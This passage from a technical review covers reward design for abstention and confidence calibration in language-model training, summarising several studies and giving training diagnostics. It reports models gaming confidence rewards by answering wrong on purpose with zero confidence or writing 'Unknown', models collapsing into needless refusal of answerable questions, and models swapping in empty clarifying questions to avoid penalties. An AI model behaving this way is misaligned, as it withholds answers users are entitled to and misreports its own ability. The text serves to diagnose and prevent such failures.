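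A rising reward in a short run doesn't rule out a collapse, and *TIAR* trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions, once per model. But the share of questions answered does show whether a model has collapsed, and the TruthRL model was still answering three quarters of them. A penalty of 1 removes the problem with GRPO's threshold, but the Natural Questions run shows that it doesn't prevent a collapse when the model gets most of its answers wrong.

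### Reporting a confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose a fix that removes the third condition. During training, the model must answer every question and report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. After training, the deployed system withholds any answer whose confidence is below the break-even probability.

To train the confidence, they use the Brier score, $(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, while reporting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. The best report is always the true probability, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The full reward is

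$$R = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

with $\alpha = 2$ in the experiments. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the average push on $c$ is $2(q-c)$. An easy question with $q = 0.9$ and a reported confidence of 0 therefore gets a strong push of 1.8. The factor $p(1-p)$ has gone, because the model answers every time and each answer gives evidence about its accuracy. (A similar factor can return if the model writes its confidence as text and almost never samples the right number. Che and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, since language models usually start out overconfident.)

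Both methods were simulated on the example with accuracies of 90% and 20%. The signal in the first column is the model's internal evidence about which group a question belongs to.

| Signal | Best possible coverage | Abstaining in training | Reporting a confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

In the language models, a small linear layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state after the question. Across three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage on questions the model could answer more than 90% of the time rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7-billion-parameter run reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

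This is good evidence that the repair avoids the collapse, but weaker evidence that the confidences identify wrong answers. A model that always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence would get a Brier score of about 0.21 at 69% accuracy and 0.055 at 94%. If the published accuracies and Brier scores cover the same questions, the trained confidences scored about the same as that constant would. The smaller model would still decline about a fifth of the questions worth answering.

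Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already used a similar reward to train a model to write its confidence in words. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and compared it with a model trained only to answer correctly. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%), but the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On six other datasets, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46. A gap of 0.21 is still large for a system that has to decide whether a confidence is above or below 0.82, so a developer should check the threshold on questions from the intended use.

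### Confidence rewards that favour wrong answers

The reward needs a correctness term because a Brier score alone measures only how well the model predicts its own success. The easiest way to get a perfect Brier score is to write nonsense and report a confidence of 0.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can also happen when a reward includes correctness but gives the confidence score too much weight. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt, with the confidence $c$ set to the true chance of being right. The log score adds $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

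| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Wrong on purpose, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second reward column, an honest attempt always gets a higher reward than a deliberate failure. With twice the Brier score, a deliberate failure gets the higher reward on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. With the log score, that threshold is about 65%.

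Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA questions. With the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. The next table gives results for the other rewards on two of the datasets: a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed, and DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy / medium / hard (% correct) | DeepMath: easy / medium / hard (% correct) |
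|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

On HotpotQA, doubling the weight of the Brier score lowered accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the formula predicts deliberate failure. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed completely, but the same reward caused almost no loss on an easier set of mathematics problems. Reducing the weight of the log score from 1 to about 0.19 kept accuracy close to normal.

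Some of the models that gave up wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. They over-abstained even though the reward has no term for abstaining and the grader counts "Unknown" as wrong. A developer who switches from rewarding abstention to rewarding confidence could therefore end up with the same constant refusals, for a different reason.

The safe reward in the table also gives little incentive to attempt the hardest questions. An honest attempt earns $q^2$ more than giving up, or only 0.01 when $q = 0.1$. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a correctness weight above 1. At their weight of 2, the same attempt earns 0.11 more than giving up.

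When training with abstention works, it may give better results than even a well-designed confidence reward. In the MATH comparison by Mohamadi and colleagues described earlier, the model trained to abstain did better at a high penalty than the one that reported a confidence. Reporting a confidence is the safer choice when the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the break-even probability. When accuracy is comfortably above that threshold, training the model to abstain directly is worth trying first.

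## Watching a training run and correcting it

Developers usually judge a training run by its average reward, but Che and colleagues showed that the average can rise while the model answers fewer and fewer questions. To catch this, developers have to log how often the model abstains, asks for clarification and cites sources on held-out prompts labelled by whether they call for caution.

### What to log

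| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Abstention on answerable and unanswerable questions, separately | Both rise together |
| Accuracy when the model has to answer | It falls |
| Share of clarifying questions that seek missing information | It falls while the number of questions rises |
| Approval requests per harmless action | It rises |
| Citations per claim, and the share that support the claim | The number rises and the share falls |
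| Response length, and the share of responses at the limit | Responses pile up at the limit |
| Share of GRPO groups in which all rewards are equal | It approaches 100%, so training has nothing to learn from |

The developer can make the model answer by removing the permission to abstain from the prompt or by starting the response with "The answer is". A few samples per question are enough to estimate an average, although Che and colleagues used 256 to judge individual questions.

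Developers should take these measurements every few steps early in the run. The models in that study had almost stopped answering by step 10, so a check every 500 steps would have shown only the end result. A change in response length alone isn't a bad sign. In the *Abstain-R1* run, responses rose briefly in length and then got steadily shorter, while accuracy and justified abstention both improved.

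### The abstention gap

The most useful single figure is the difference between the two abstention rates:

$$G = P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{unanswerable}) - P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{answerable})$$

A useful model might abstain on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, for a gap of 0.70. A model that nearly always abstains might do so on 98% and 90%, for a gap of 0.08. Someone who tested only unanswerable questions would prefer the second model. A model that always abstains, never abstains or abstains at random has a gap of zero, whatever the mix of questions. F1 lacks this property, which is why a program that always abstained could get an F1 of about 64 in the earlier example.

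The gap still needs other figures beside it. These gaps come from the abstention rates in *Abstain-R1*:

| Training | Abstention gap (points) | Answerable questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9.4 | 48.8 |
| Example responses only | 34.6 | 55.4 |
| Many more example responses | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Full training, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.2 | 46.1 |
| Full training, penalty of 1 | 47.7 | 57.2 |

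The untrained model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. The two fully trained models had almost the same gap between these abstention rates, but one was 11 percentage points more accurate on answerable questions. The model with the largest gap was less accurate than the untrained model.

Two models with the same gap can also make very different mistakes. A model that abstains on 98% of unanswerable questions and 28% of answerable ones has a gap of 0.70, and so does a model that abstains on 72% and 2%. If 50 of 1,000 user questions are unanswerable, the first model needlessly declines 266 questions and answers 1 that it should have declined. The second needlessly declines 19 and answers 14 that it should have declined.

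When a question has an answer the model may not know, its label should depend on the model. The question counts as "answerable" if the model's accuracy when made to answer is above the break-even probability, so the developer has to update the labels as the model learns. The test set also needs to be large enough to measure the gap precisely. A gap of 0.70 is uncertain by about ±0.04 with 500 questions of each kind, and by about ±0.10 with 100 of each.

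The same subtraction works for other behaviours. In the clarifying-question experiment described earlier, the full reward produced a gap between ambiguous and clear questions of 61 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 78 points for Gemma-2-9B.

### Telling four failures apart

A fall in the number of answers can have at least four causes, which call for different corrections.

| Failure | Abstention on answerable questions | Accuracy when made to answer | Other signs | First correction to try |
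|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price set too high | High, mostly on harder questions | Unchanged, and below break-even on the declined questions | Changing the price changes coverage | Lower the penalty for errors |
| Collapse in training | Near 100% on easy and hard questions alike | Unchanged, and above break-even on many declined questions | Reward levels off at what constant abstention earns | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the method |
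| Lost ability | Steady or slowly rising | Falls | Errors rise, or the model declines more questions to avoid them | Return to an earlier checkpoint and train more gently |
| Answers cut off | Low, yet few responses contain an answer | Recovers with a higher limit | Many responses end exactly at the limit | Ask for the answer first, or raise the limit |

A developer can tell an excessive penalty for wrong answers from a collapse into abstention by making the model answer the questions it declined. Mohamadi and colleagues' most cautious MATH model declined problems that were, on average, hard enough to justify abstaining under its penalty. Che and colleagues' collapsed model, in contrast, still got nearly all of the easy questions right when forced to answer them. Lowering the penalty might have prevented that collapse, but it would do little once the model had stopped producing answers to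 score.

Cut-off answers can also cause real abstentions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time when it has room to finish, but a fifth of its answers hit the length limit and count as wrong. Its chance of earning credit is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the break-even is 0.82, it does better to abstain, since an abstention is short enough to fit. The developer should also run the forced-answer test with a higher limit, especially after a run like the legal experiment, where long responses left no room for the answer.

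### AWA-RL: changing the reward for abstaining during training

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), gives each question its own reward for abstaining and adjusts it during training. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the reward for abstaining is also the break-even probability, the chance of being correct at which answering and abstaining earn the same on average.

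Before this training, they estimate the chance $p_i$ that the model answers question $i$ correctly, counting any estimate below 0.05 as 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is

$$R_i = 1 - p_i^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, abstaining on a question with $p_i = 0.3$ earns 0.7, while answering earns 0.3 on average. The model should answer whenever $p_i$ is above 0.5, exactly as under a fixed reward of 0.5. But the difference between the right choice and the wrong one is twice as large, at 0.4 here instead of 0.2. Lowering $\gamma$ does move the threshold. At $\gamma = 0.2$, answering pays whenever $p_i$ is above about 0.25.

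The reward also depends on how often the model abstains across the whole batch. Let $m$ be the expected share of abstentions, which is the average of $R_i$ over the batch, and let $a$ be the actual share. The final reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} R_i - \dfrac{a-m}{1-m}\,(1+R_i) & \text{if } a \ge m \\[2ex] R_i + \dfrac{m-a}{m}\,(1-R_i) & \text{if } a < m \end{cases}$$

Suppose $m = 0.25$ and a question has $R_i = 0.4$. The reward for abstaining on that question drops to 0.12 if the model abstains on 40% of the batch, rises to 0.76 if it abstains on 10%, and is −1 if it abstains on everything. Zhang and colleagues smooth the adjustment over several steps so that it doesn't react to chance differences between batches.

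This adjustment can prevent a collapse but probably can't reverse one. Once the model abstains in every response in a group, they all get the same −1 and the model learns nothing from that group. The penalty therefore has to take effect while some responses still contain answers.

The table shows averages over three sets of 1,000 questions. These models first imitated 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model.

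| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 50.9 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.125$ | 54.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 |

At $\gamma = 0.2$, the model's correct answers fell by 2.3 points and its wrong answers fell by 15.7 points. It made about as many errors as the model with a fixed reward of 0.2 but gave 4 points more correct answers. The harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on answered questions rose from 0.556 without a reward for abstaining to 0.585.

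The averages hide the fact that the model abstained more on the easier dataset, though. It abstained on 34.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the version without a reward for abstaining got 59.1% right. On MuSiQue, where that version got only 39.2% right, the model abstained on just 13.7% and still answered 46.8% wrongly. All of the lost accuracy came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where correct answers fell by 8.3 points. Logging each dataset separately would show this during training.

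The difference was much larger for models that skipped the worked examples. A fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led to 99.9% abstention, while AWA-RL at $\gamma = 0.2$ got 45.9% right and abstained on 24.6%. The failure under the fixed reward is better described as a collapse in training than as "catastrophic reward hacking", the term Zhang and colleagues use, because constant abstention brought only 0.05 per question. A model trained without any reward for abstaining got 49.3% right. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO's rescaling makes a reward of 0.05 affect the update as much as a reward of 0.5.

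The only ablation varied $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the per-question estimate without the batch adjustment, or the reverse, so their results can't show which part prevented the collapse. Every test question had an answer, so nobody can compute an abstention gap from them.

### Other ways to adjust the reward

*TIAR* estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly from the current group of responses, rather than from a test before training. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that are right, it adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. It doesn't change the reward because GRPO compares responses within a group, so a higher reward for abstaining would also lower the advantage of a correct answer. Take a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, with the usual rewards of 1, −1 and 0. The correct answer has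 an advantage of 1.89. Raising the reward for abstaining to $1 - 2\hat p = 0.5$ cuts this to 1.26, on a hard question where correct answers are rare. AWA-RL changes the reward, so it should have this side effect.

The measured benefit of *TIAR* is small. Changing the reward directly lowered accuracy by 0.76 points compared with the ordinary three-valued reward. In single training runs, adjusting the advantage instead gave a better abstention F1 than the ordinary reward on 17 of 31 datasets and better accuracy on 11 of 24, which is close to what chance would produce.

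*KARL* uses a blunter rule. If any response in the group is correct, abstaining earns −1, and if none is, abstaining earns +1. The group size therefore effectively sets the threshold for abstaining, meaning the chance of being right below which abstaining earns more on average than answering. With seven answers besides the abstention, that threshold is about 0.2, which is too low for a use where errors do serious harm.

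*KARL* first trains on half of the questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, to avoid the early collapse described in the last section. Llama-3.1-8B ended up answering 42.7% of Natural Questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the three-valued reward. When the first stage covered all the questions instead of half, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

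*Honesty Is a Race* suggests changing the reward on a schedule. Its main experiments use a logic task where a model can either claim something for a fixed reward or attempt a proof that a program checks. Three runs started with a high reward for valid proofs and lowered it once the model had improved, and at least 67% of responses stayed honest. In runs that used the lower reward throughout, the honest share fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a low penalty for errors and raise it once the model's accuracy passes the intended break-even probability.

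Rewarding attempts too generously caused the opposite problem in a related task, where models could either call a program correct for a fixed reward or try to show that it had a bug. When the average reward for an attempt started at three times the fixed reward, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. By analogy, too large a reward for answering could make models guess at unanswerable questions again.

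### Setting rewards against each other

A model trained to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing harmless ones that look suspicious. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that such models settle on a refusal before working out what the request means. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two opposed rewards on harmful requests. One encouraged the written reasoning to explore an unsafe reading of the request, and the other required the final answer to be safe. On harmless requests, which made up half of the training data, they rewarded helpfulness.

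Adding the two rewards and applying the sum to the whole response didn't work well. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made the answers to them less helpful. Kim and Kumar then trained only on responses whose answers still had room to become safer, but this reduced exploration in the reasoning. They succeeded when they rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, with a GRPO advantage for each.

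The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to help. A model rewarded only for safe answers on harmful requests scored 0.892, and one trained on the sum of the two rewards scored 0.910. Each model averages the weights from four training runs, so the spread between runs is unknown. The combined measure also overrates blanket refusal. It is a quadratic mean, so a model that refused everything, with perfect safety and no helpfulness, would score 0.71. That model would score zero on a measure that subtracted the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones.

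For abstention, the equivalent might be to reward the reasoning for a serious attempt at the question and the final response for choosing correctly between answering and abstaining. Kim and Kumar didn't test this, and it may be harder because the correct choice can depend on what the model knows, which changes during training, whereas whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model's knowledge.

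Studies of models' internal activations suggest that refusing for safety and abstaining for lack of knowledge overlap only partly. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two behaviours in six models using 213 matched sets of prompts. A classifier trained to detect requests that call for a safety refusal also detected questions beyond the model's knowledge, with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions detected the safety requests with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports partial overlap. The overlap makes it plausible that training one behaviour affects the other, but it doesn't show that a training method for one will work for the other.

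Making a model abstain less may carry more safety risk than making it abstain more. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* that suppressing abstention inside a model can also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Li and Gu trained a model to abstain more and found no such damage. Their model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and refused no harmless ones. A developer who is correcting over-abstention should therefore also log refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

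### Choosing what to change

Changing the penalty for wrong answers makes sense when the model abstains where it should under its current reward, but users want more answers or fewer errors. This is the easiest change to make and the easiest to misuse, because lowering the penalty will make the model answer more questions even if the real fault is a grader that rejects correct answers.

When needless abstentions cluster in one subject or type of question, the training data need changing. Adding answerable examples of that kind is safer than changing the overall share of unanswerable questions, because changing the share can have opposite effects on different starting models. Zhang and colleagues used 30% unanswerable questions and a right-or-wrong reward. Their model trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, and its correct answers fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The model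 that had first imitated worked examples abstained on 1.8%, and its accuracy rose slightly.

If the reward model scores the policy's needless abstentions above correct answers, more training will make the problem worse. The developer should stop the run, label a sample of those abstentions as rejected responses, and retrain the reward model on them. If the reward is right but the model declines questions it can answer and most groups have equal rewards, the developer should change the training method. One option, proposed by Che and colleagues, is to have the model report its confidence. In either case, the developer should restart from a checkpoint where the model still answers, and change one thing at a time.

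Any of these corrections can lead the model to a different cautious behaviour. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 1. Answering then scores −0.4 on average, so the model abstains for 0. To reduce abstention, the developer deducts 0.5 for each abstention on an answerable question. If clarifying questions aren't scored, the model now does best by asking "Could you tell me more about what you mean?", which still earns 0. The abstention rate falls, but the user is no better off. Scoring the whole conversation fixes this, because the model still has to answer or abstain after the user replies, and a small penalty per question discourages the delay.

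To notice such a switch, the developer should sort every response into one category: a direct answer, an abstention, a clarifying question, an approval request, a refusal, or nothing usable. If abstentions on answerable questions fall from 30% to 4% but direct answers rise only from 70% to 72%, the remaining 24% of responses have moved to the other categories.

Zhang and colleagues also rewarded their search agent for citing all the evidence an answer needed. The agent could have earned this reward by citing every document it found, so they had the judge deduct points for irrelevant citations. *Abstain-R1* similarly splits the reward for abstaining on unanswerable questions, giving 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing, so that a stock phrase earns less than a third of the reward.
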